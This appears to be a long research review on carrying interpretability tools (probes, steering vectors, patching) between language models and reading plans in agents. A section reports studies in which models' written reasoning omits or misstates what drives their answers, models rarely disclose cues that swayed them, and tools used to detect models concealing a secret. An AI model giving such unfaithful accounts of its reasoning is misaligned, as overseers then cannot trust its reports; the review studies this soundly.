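sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − *c*²), with κ = ‖*L*‖ ‖*t*‖ / ‖*L t*‖

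Here ‖*L*‖ is the most that *L* stretches any direction, so κ is large when *L* stretches the tool much less than that. In the two-number example, take a steering vector (0.6, 0.8), which mixes topic and rhyme, and a map fitted only on the questions. The coverage is 0.6. B's own vector would be (1.6, 0.6), but the map gives (0, 0.6), which is 69 degrees away. With κ = 1.17, the bound on sin θ is 0.94, which is exactly the sine of that angle.

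Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. But recovery can differ widely between tools with similar coverage. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, ARC had coverage of 0.58 and recovery of 16 per cent, while TruthfulQA had coverage of 0.64 and recovery of 77 per cent.

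Coverage also doesn't show which pairs of models correspond well, since the theorem assumes a linear correspondence. To compare pairs, the researchers inserted mapped activations into B and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source model whose mapped activations changed them least raised refusal recovery from 54 to 67 per cent without any task prompts.

### Better fits, probes and steering

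A map that predicts B's activations more accurately does not always carry tools better. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared ridge regression and several more flexible maps with a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles among the directions it covers, in 30 model pairs from four families. When fitted on 600 neutral sentences, the rotation predicted B's activations worst but carried probes best, with a median AUC of 0.88, against 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. Ridge regression reduces its error by shrinking directions in which neutral text varies little, and a probe may depend on those directions.

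Alpman and Altun also tested whether probes lose accuracy because part of them lies outside the directions that the fitting sentences cover best. Across their tasks, the size of that part didn't correlate with how well a probe transferred. They kept the fitting sentences fixed, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the coverage theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' data, coverage also didn't predict which refusal pairs would do well under a fixed map. Changing the prompts helped in both studies, so coverage seems a better guide to choosing prompts than to choosing models.

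Reading also seems to transfer more reliably than steering. Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment directions among three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, while carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds they had set in advance. The best probe for truthfulness was a weak steering vector even within one model. Plan tools that steer with a probe's weights, as in the Sokoban experiments, could therefore fail to steer even if the carried probe reads the plan well.

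Tools may be easier to transfer between closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe to the same layer of models distilled from it, without any map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers a whole sparse autoencoder between two sizes of model in one family, and reports that probes on its features work on average without retraining. This could reduce the training needed for a new autoencoder. Neither paper tests probes for plans.

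### When the label depends on the model

Most of these tools detect a property of the text, such as whether a review is positive, so the correct result is the same for both models. But a plan depends on what a particular model will do. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B ended the carrot couplet with different words, so a perfectly translated probe for "rabbit" should give different results on the two models.

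Alpman and Altun tested one such label: whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. One type of probe had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on B and 0.62 when carried over, while a simpler type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On prompts where the user's view was wrong, the models agreed only slightly on when to give in (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and this disagreement explained nearly all of the simpler probe's loss. Over all prompts, more of the loss came from the direction itself.

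Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that such labels can still transfer when models behave more alike. Their study transferred probes that detect questions a model cannot answer correctly. These questions overlapped moderately between models (κ of 0.56 to 0.65), and the transferred probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance performance. A plan probe may therefore work best on prompts that lead both models to the same rhyme.

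### Do similar activations mean similar reasoning?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no map. For each model, one subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the dot products between every pair of prompts. If *p* and *q* are matching entries in the two models' tables,

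CKA = Σ *p q* / √(Σ *p*² · Σ *q*²)

A CKA value of 1 means that the prompts have the same arrangement in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at a decision point, the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but reason differently, so findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer.

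CKA is a poor guide to whether a linear map will work, though. In the four-prompt example above, a linear map connects the two models perfectly, but CKA is only 0.86 because the scale of one direction is doubled. If A varied equally along 13 directions and B stretched one of them enormously, CKA would fall to about 0.28, even though a linear map would still be exact. CKA can also be high when there are no learned tools to share. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

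The figure of 0.274 is doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same paper reports elsewhere for deep layers. Armstrong and colleagues, who also used the last token but rescaled every activation to the same length, found a CKA of 0.84 at the middle layer and 0.76 at the final one. These measurements conflict, and the smaller decline that Armstrong and colleagues found is more consistent with the success of correctness directions carried over between models at three-quarters of the depth.

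Usama and Chang also found that models can share information without using it. A probe trained on one model predicted another's correct answers with 66 per cent accuracy, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information changed 1.5 per cent of answers in a first test and 5.5 per cent in a broader one. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' correctness result, because they used their direction to score answers supplied by the researcher, not to steer a model. Their refusal direction did change behaviour, so at least some transferred directions are causal.

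Usama and Chang also report that removing a single attention head matters less under grouped-query attention. Removing the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of answers in four models that they class as having ordinary multi-head attention, and 20 per cent in two with grouped-query attention. But this classification looks wrong, because two of the four are Qwen2.5 models, which also use grouped-query attention, and a third, the original 2B Gemma, shares one set of keys and values among all its heads. They also used only 30 problems per model, so the results are little evidence about the effect of the attention design.

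### Do circuits overlap across families?

Even if two models' activations correspond, the models may compute with them differently. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) tried to measure this in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They built feature circuits for the same tasks in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, matched features whose activations correlate, and computed a transfer coefficient, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For modular arithmetic, they report 0.68 to 0.73 between model families and 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B. For working out what a pronoun refers to, they report 0.38 to 0.52 between families.

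That last figure is impossible if each connection matches at most one other. The two arithmetic circuits have 3,412 and 8,923 connections, so even if the larger contained all of the smaller, the coefficient would be 3,412 / 8,923 = 0.38. The same problem affects factual recall in these two models, where the maximum would be 0.53 but the paper reports 0.74. Perhaps several connections in one circuit can match the same one in the other, but the paper does not say so. It also gives no coefficient for unrelated circuits, which would show how much overlap to expect by chance. And the circuits leave out attention, which carries the rhyme between tokens in the Gemma models. These coefficients are not a sound basis for estimating how much planning circuits overlap.

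The better evidence comes from individual comparisons. For example, Claude and Llama 3.1 8B use similar steps to find a state's capital. Such comparisons show that two model families can share the outline of a computation, but they don't involve planning and can't show how often computations overlap in general.

### What a plan would add

No published study appears to have used a map between two language models to carry over a tool for reading plans. Ma and Rui, for instance, trained separate probes for each model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) may come closest. It takes the Jacobian lens's vector for a word in one model, rotates it into another model's coordinates and tests whether it steers that model towards the word. The rotation is derived from other words, so the experiment does test transfer. But the researchers add the vector at every position from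 the sixteenth onwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second model has planned the word for a particular place.

To map a plan from one model to another, a researcher would first have to match token positions. The studies above mostly avoid this problem by using the last token of the same text. With couplets, the researcher would need to pair line break with line break and cue word with cue word, even where the tokenizers divide the text differently. The mapping should also be fitted on couplets with many different rhymes, because the ARC result suggests that activations from ordinary poems, or from another token in the same couplets, might not cover the plan.

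The layers have to correspond too. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned which layers of model A best predict each layer of model B, in 42 pairs of models. The matching layers came in roughly the same order in both models, but each layer of B drew on a band of layers in A, and predictions were worse when it could use only one. They studied only the last token. If a plan moves between tokens, the mapping would also have to match the depth at which it moves, and some models may never move it.

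A map can produce a plan readout for a model that doesn't use a plan at that position. For example, a probe carried from Gemma-3-27B to Qwen3-32B might read the rhyme correctly at the line break, even though Qwen hardly uses it there. The map could even make Qwen appear to have a plan when it has none. Gemma's plan depends on the first line, which is also in Qwen's input, so the map might predict Gemma's plan from Qwen's representation of the cue word. One useful control would be to fit the same map from Qwen's earliest layers, where any success would probably come from the input alone.

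A causal test would also be difficult because even Qwen's own steering vector has no clear effect at the line break, so the denominator of the recovery formula would be close to zero. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues left out target models whose own tool didn't work. If a carried vector did nothing in Qwen, it would be unclear whether the map had failed or had correctly produced a vector that has no effect in Qwen.

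A first experiment could avoid this by using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, since steering at the line break changes the rhyme in both. The researcher could fit the map on couplets covering eight rhymes, then use it to carry over a steering vector that switches between two other rhymes. The carried-over vector could then be compared with the second model's own vector and with a random vector sent through the same map.

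## What changes when a plan runs through written reasoning and many tool calls?

The models in the rhyme experiments had to keep a plan for about one line. Language models now often work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent's plan may have to last the whole task, and the network's activations hold only part of the plan.

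### How an agent works

At each step, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It usually writes some reasoning, then a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, describe the loop with three functions:

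*h*(*t*) = *u*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)),  *a*(*t*) = π(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*)),  *E*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*E*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest observation, such as the text of a web page, *h*(*t*) is the agent's memory, *a*(*t*) is its action and *E*(*t*) is the state of the outside world. The language model mainly supplies π. The surrounding software often decides what stays in memory, and *f* may depend on a website that the researchers don't control.

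Suppose a coding agent plans to repair a function, run the tests and then update the documentation. While it writes the repair, its activations may represent the next few lines of code. The order of the three tasks may be in its written reasoning or in a to-do file, and the software running the agent may run the tests automatically, whatever the model plans. In a transformer, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so later steps can still use them as long as the software keeps the text. If the software replaces old text with a summary to save space, anything that was only in the activations is lost.

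Models can complete longer and longer tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long human testers take to finish it. In METR's original results, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The measure doesn't show how many steps an agent takes. Models also do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, when models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful.

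### Why explaining one token is not enough

Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures from trajectory-level ones. In a surface-level failure, the model makes a local error, such as leaving a bracket out of a command. In a trajectory-level failure, each command may be well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing, and the consequences develop over several steps.

In one example, an agent has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics for Portugal on espn.com. It searches Google for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicks on "Cristiano Ronaldo" and ends up on Wikipedia. The agent left ESPN out of its search, which probably made it more likely to end up on the wrong site. Suppose it then finds a table on the Wikipedia page and copies the totals into its answer. Each later step makes sense given the page the agent is reading. A researcher who traced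 the final number through the network would find that the model had copied it correctly from the table, but this wouldn't explain why the answer came from the wrong site.

The researcher would have to go back to the search query, with no way to know in advance that this was the step to examine. Patching is also harder than with couplets, where two prompts can differ by a single word. If a second run includes "espn" in the query, it gets a different results page and follows a different link, and after that the two records have few matching tokens. The website may also change between runs, so the same computation in the model can lead to a different outcome. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each of an agent's components separately doesn't explain the agent's behaviour, because each output becomes part of a later input.

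To test existing tools, Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, they gave the model a list of the actions available on a live web page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6 per cent weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked "Shop". The researchers think such errors usually happen because the model commits to a strategy the page doesn't allow, such as searching.

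They had little success finding a small set of components responsible for these errors. Their best combination of changes to attention heads and perceptrons corrected 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions but made 2.4 per cent of the valid ones invalid. They also tried to create matched pairs of runs for patching by removing the model's chosen action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two runs soon diverged.

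Linear probes did better. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the action would be invalid with an AUC of 0.80. The researchers also used another probe's weights as a steering vector at the point where the model begins to name the page element. This corrected up to 85 per cent of the invalid actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. When they changed the list of actions from JSON format to a numbered list, keeping the same model and tasks, the correction rate fell to 58 per cent. Even a change in how software presents the options can therefore weaken a tool.

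The steering result is more encouraging than one might expect from the paper's general argument, since a change at one layer and position corrected most of the errors. But an action counts as corrected if it is on the list, and it could still lead the agent to the wrong site. The probes also read the same step where the error appears, so they don't show whether the agent committed to its strategy earlier in the run.

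### Does the agent need a tool?

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to predict from an agent's activations whether its next step needed a tool. They used two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and records of multi-step tasks from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset. For each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, at six layers in GPT-OSS and four in Gemma. They passed these averages through public sparse autoencoders and trained a linear probe on the resulting features to make the prediction.

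They then applied each probe, without refitting it, to another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The table also gives the results for probes on the raw activations and the score from always answering "tool". The paper does not report the BFCL figures in the last row, which are calculated from its rates of missed and unnecessary tool calls. Those rates imply that about 88 per cent of the steps needed a tool.

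| Method | GPT-OSS, Nemotron | Gemma, Nemotron | GPT-OSS, BFCL | Gemma, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Always "tool" | about 52% | about 51% | about 88% | about 88% |

The probes clearly detected useful information on Nemotron, but none of them beat the constant answer on BFCL, so these figures are not good evidence that the probes transferred. A second probe, which classified the next tool call as low, medium or high risk, did worse, agreeing with the BFCL labels only 46.6 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 43.7 per cent for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater had to assign those labels by rough rules, so mistakes in the labels may explain some of the disagreement.

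It is also doubtful that the first probe reads a plan. Its labels come from the correct next action in the dataset, which may not be what the model would do. When GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed, the probe still predicted "tool" about 75.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as its 74 per cent rate on tool-requiring steps in general. If the probe detected the model's intention to call a tool, it should have predicted "tool" less often when the model didn't call one. It seems to detect that the task requires a tool, which is useful for catching omissions but is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

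Tatsat and Shater also removed the features that mattered most to the probe. This changed the probe's answer in some of the ten steps they tested for each model. They did not test whether it changed the agent's action, and leave that to future work.

### Legal moves and internal maps

An agent needs to know something about what its actions will do, and probes can find this knowledge even when the model's output probabilities suggest it is missing. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans for two simple planning problems. One was Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks one at a time, and the other was a delivery problem with packages and aeroplanes. They stopped each plan at a random step, added each possible next action in turn and trained linear probes to predict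 whether the rules allowed that action. From the middle layers onwards, the probes had F1 scores of nearly 1.0.

They also checked whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. In Blocksworld, models trained on random sequences of legal moves passed this test in 80 per cent of plans, compared with 9 per cent for models trained on near-optimal plans. The second group still solved almost every new problem of the kind they were trained on. They had learned to put nearly all the probability on one good move, so a legal move's low probability didn't mean that they confused it with an illegal one.

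A model can represent which moves are legal without having a plan, though. The training problems had three to five blocks. On problems with six to ten, the probes still worked well on the models trained on random moves, but these models never reached the goal. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use the legality information to choose their moves. They also fine-tuned Llama 3, but it planned too poorly for them to compare model families.

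*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to reading an agent's plan. GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, choosing one move at a time with the whole grid in its prompt. The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model's written reasoning and three just after it. They then used a small non-linear probe to predict from these activations what was on each square.

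The decoded map was correct for 75 per cent of squares before reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but missed many walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been good moves on the decoded map, so the agent may have been navigating sensibly with an inaccurate map. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent of squares, compared with 75.7 per cent for the non-linear probe, so a researcher who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that there was hardly any map.

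To read the plan itself, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. The decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from afterwards. The activations from before reasoning gave better results for sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder still got all five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, about 22 of the 300 test runs. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because an agent heading for a goal often repeats the same move.

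The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move. Alternatively, the tokens after the reasoning may not need to encode the route because the written text already contains it. The model can look back at that text for the later moves, but the decoder was given only three tokens.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information at those tokens. Patching them in a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves. Patching affected the moves only when it covered every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the move.

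### Three tools against a plain reader

An agent's record already shows much of what it is doing, so a tool that reads activations should be compared with someone who just reads the record. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Would this change your answer?*, as part of work for Anthropic. They asked whether interpretability tools help predict how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

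They first built an automated system, CHIVE, to find unexpected behaviours and test their causes. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to see what affects that behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain some code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. After CHIVE renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

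Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by no more than 15. Another language model, the predictor, read the claim and the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, the predictor could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

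- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation in ordinary words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* lists the most active features at chosen tokens, with a short label for each.

The table shows each predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where guessing would score 0.5.

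| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. On the Gemma claims, giving Opus more requests or tokens made no difference, and an overnight automated search for better instructions didn't help either.

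The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". This made Opus less accurate on true claims and more accurate on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma requested information about a streaming channel and filled in the name "xqc", which was the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

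Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. The autoencoder's output explicitly linked the edited part of the prompt to the behaviour in only 3 of 479 true claims. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, a concept that appeared in the activations but not in the prompt was a strong clue. With natural behaviours, the cause is usually already visible in the prompt. The causal link may be present in the activations but missed by the tools, or it may be absent, in which case researchers would need to examine weights or circuits.

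Plan-reading tools may still be useful despite this result. The predictors could only read activations, so the test excluded patching and steering, which have provided the best evidence about plans. About 91 per cent of the prompts came from ordinary chats and the responses were short, so the test provides little evidence about long agent runs. The test also scored tools only on whether they helped predict the effect of an edit, so a tool that correctly revealed a planned word would get no credit unless the word helped with that prediction.

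Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports, for example to judge whether a model knew it was concealing something. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say the tools can still provide evidence about such internal states. But they advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive, and point out that most of Anthropic's case studies don't report what someone could have learned from the transcript alone.

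Karvonen and colleagues make a related point about rhyme planning, which researchers had also observed with a natural-language autoencoder. They found that two Claude models could often guess this explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Opus 4.1 included planning among its first three guesses in 8 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 10. These results may overstate how easy the explanation is to guess, because both models could have learned about Anthropic's earlier rhyme study during training.

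### Reading the written plan

A new model's plans are easiest to read in its written reasoning, because the same reader works on any model that writes its reasoning down. It doesn't work on models that reason in hidden vectors. But how much the text reveals about the model's next action varies a good deal.

When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on, reading the conversation alone gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning. The visible reasoning probably helped, though the two tests used different claims. The activation-reading tools again added nothing.

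The study also found cases where the reasoning was misleading or incomplete. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and gave the show's popularity as the reason. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. When a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, it didn't mention in its reasoning how it would portray him, so someone reading the plan would have missed the most important departure from the request.

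Models also differ in how well they report what influenced them. Karvonen and colleagues added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, then asked each model why it had given its answer. Where the cue had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 9 per cent of cases and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 38 per cent. When the cue was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, the figures were 1 per cent and zero. The models explained their answers afterwards and ran without written reasoning, so these results are only indirect evidence about plans written in advance.

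Training can make such reports more frequent without making them more accurate. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour, its explanations cited the cue as an influence in 59 per cent of the multiple-choice cases where the cue had mattered, but also in 58 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model did better after training, with 70 and 29 per cent respectively.

Reliability can also vary between versions of the same model. Emami and colleagues trained some of their Gemma planners to write out the state of the world after every action. The share of plans with an incorrect state ranged from almost none to 29 per cent, depending on the problem and the training data. Even a version that usually wrote the correct states could plan badly. On the delivery problem, one version wrote an incorrect state in 3 per cent of its plans but reached the goal in only 5 per cent.

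## How is a tool adapted to a new model, and how can one tell a missing plan from a blind tool?

When a plan-reading tool finds nothing in a new model, the model may have no plan, or the tool may not suit the model. Positive results can also mislead, because some tools find apparent structure even in networks with random weights. The experiments on Sokoban agents and rhymes suggest an order of steps that makes both mistakes less likely.

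### An order of work

1. Confirm that the new model shows the behaviour. A model that can't rhyme has no rhyme to plan. When Ma and Rui patched the cue word in Qwen3-0.6B, only 1 per cent of completions took the new rhyme, so this model's low score at the line break says almost nothing about planning. The scoring rule matters as well. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60 per cent of the time under a strict rule, but 80 per cent when a shared vowel was enough.
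2. Fix the definition of planning before seeing any results. Qwen3-14B plans its rhymes if steering only has to change the last word, but hardly does if the rest of the line has to prepare for it. A researcher who picks a definition afterwards can report either answer.
3. Realign token positions and layers, because their numbers often don't carry over between models.
4. Sweep positions and layers for the planning site. The best site can move even when the task stays the same, as it did between the DRC agents and the ResNet. A sweep tries hundreds of sites and some will do well by luck, so the researcher should choose a site on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.
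5. Refit the readout and compare it with baselines. The probe needs new labels because the new model will write different lines, and it may need a new concept, as in Mini PacMan. Its score means little without the score of a similar probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.
6. Retune the strength of the intervention. A vector that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong makes the model write nonsense. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, use a simple routine for this. They set the strength on five separate prompts so that the text stays coherent, then compare the vector with a random direction of the same length.
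7. Test whether the model uses the information. It is worth replacing the whole activation as well as applying the fitted tool, because a replacement works however the model encodes the plan.
8. Report what failed, including the positions, layers and strengths that had no effect. Without that list, readers can't tell a thorough search from a narrow one.

### From Gemma-3-27B to Qwen3-32B

Ma and Rui ran the couplet test on both of these models, so their results show where a careless port would go wrong.

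Qwen3-32B passes the first check. Patching the cue word in all layers made 76 per cent of completions use the other rhyme, which couldn't happen in a model that rarely rhymed. For the second, suppose a planning site is any position other than the cue word where patching redirects the rhyme. If the cue word counted, almost any model that can rhyme would pass.

The token positions must be adapted next. In "a sudden sense of fright," the cue word is two tokens before the line break in Gemma, but in Qwen3 the token at that position is "of". A script that kept Gemma's offset would patch the activations at "of", which depend only on the text up to that point. That text is the same in both prompts, so the patch would replace a vector with an identical one and have no effect. The researcher might then conclude that Qwen3 ignores the cue word.

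Gemma's best layer for patching the line break was layer 33 of 62, which corresponds to about layer 34 of Qwen3's 64, but this is only a starting point for the sweep. At 100 completions for each site, sweeping six positions in every layer takes 6 × 64 × 100 = 38,400 completions. Patching all layers at once at each position takes only 600 and shows which positions are worth sweeping layer by layer. The donor activations have to come from Qwen3 itself, because its vectors have 5,120 numbers and Gemma's have 5,376.

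A false positive is most likely at the readout step. The probe does well at Qwen3-32B's line break, so a researcher who relied on the probe alone would report a plan. But patching at the line break redirects only 1 per cent of completions.

Testing only the line break could produce a false negative. A hook in the wrong place or a model that can't rhyme would also give a result of 1 per cent. Patching the cue word rules out both problems. At the best single layer, it redirected 74 per cent of Qwen3-32B's completions, so the code worked and the model was using the rhyme information at the cue word.

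Patching has no strength to tune, which is a good reason to start with it. Ma and Rui also found nothing at Qwen3's line break when they tried steering, but they multiplied every vector by 1.5. That null result would be more convincing if it held at a few higher strengths.

Finally, the researcher should say what the test left open, such as whether the model prepares for the rhyme within the line. The sample was also small, so the 95 per cent intervals for the larger Qwen3 models reach as high as 21 per cent at the line break's best layer. This rules out an effect as large as Gemma's but not a small one.

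### What a null result can mean

If the sweep finds no planning site, three explanations remain, and different experiments can separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | check whether the earlier output prepares for the later one | no more preparation than chance, although the positive controls work |
| A plan elsewhere | patch other positions and layers, singly and together | another site changes the behaviour |
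| A plan in another form | replace the whole activation at the original site | the behaviour changes, although the probe or steering vector failed |

Researchers can easily conclude that a model has no plan when they have looked for it at the wrong token. The "-ight" feature that *What's the plan?* found in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break. A search for rhyme features at the line break would miss it, even though steering at the cue word changes Llama's rhyme. In Qwen3, Ma and Rui found that patching the tokens they tested after the line break one at a time never redirected the rhyme, which leaves fewer places to look for a plan.

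A plan encoded in another form may need a different probe or concept, as the grid-navigation agent's map did. Replacing the whole activation requires no assumption about the encoding. If that doesn't change the model's behaviour, a better probe at the same site probably won't reveal a plan that the model uses there, unless the model has a second route to the same behaviour.

The absence of a plan is the hardest of the three to establish. Failed searches are evidence of absence only if the same methods find plans where they do exist. The case is stronger if a simpler process can explain the behaviour, as when a model chooses a rhyme only at the last word, by looking back at the first line.

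### Patching two sites at once

A model may depend on two sites in a way that patching one at a time can't detect. Suppose one model chooses its rhyme from the cue word alone, while another switches to a new rhyme only if the cue word and the line break both carry it. In this table, 0 means the original rhyme and 1 means the new one.

| Intervention | Cue word | Line break | Rhyme if only the cue word matters | Rhyme if both must agree |
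|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the cue word | 1 | 1 (recomputed) | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the line break | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the cue word and hold the line break | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary patching covers the first three rows, where the two models behave identically. When a researcher patches the cue word, the network recomputes the line break from it, so both positions end up with the new rhyme. The models differ only in the last row. Ma and Rui do not report that combination, so their results are consistent with both a Qwen3 that does not use the line break and one that requires it to agree with the cue word.

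Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a general measure of such interactions. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the output when the first site has state *u* and the second has state *v*, with 0 for the original state. They calculate

*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

If *T* is zero, changing the second site has the same effect whatever the state of the first. In the table, *T* is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the model that uses only the cue word and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the other.

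They also prove how much single-site patching can miss in an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of two sites and the second site responds linearly to the first. The function has ten coefficients, but patching one site at a time determines only seven combinations of them, leaving 30 per cent undetermined. With five sites, 40 of the 56 combinations are undetermined, or 71.4 per cent.

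Real networks are less regular, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching always detected at least some of this kind of cubic interaction. But in 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction's mean-square signal was more than ten times as large when both sites were patched.

Kadu and colleagues then measured *T* in a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people received something. In the median run, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, though the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication also found small interactions in all eight types of prompt, but the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. So measurements made one site at a time may often combine well. But this is only one circuit, and because the researchers fixed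 the later head's output, they did not test whether the earlier head changes it.

### Stating the assumptions

An ordinary patching study of Qwen3 assumes that the line break and the cue word do not interact as they do in the last row. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to disclose such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim. Patching studies usually assume that the patched components cover all the causal routes, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant route, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. Researchers who remove the information a probe found also assume that it was in one place and that they removed all of it. If the network spreads the information widely, the removal may change nothing.

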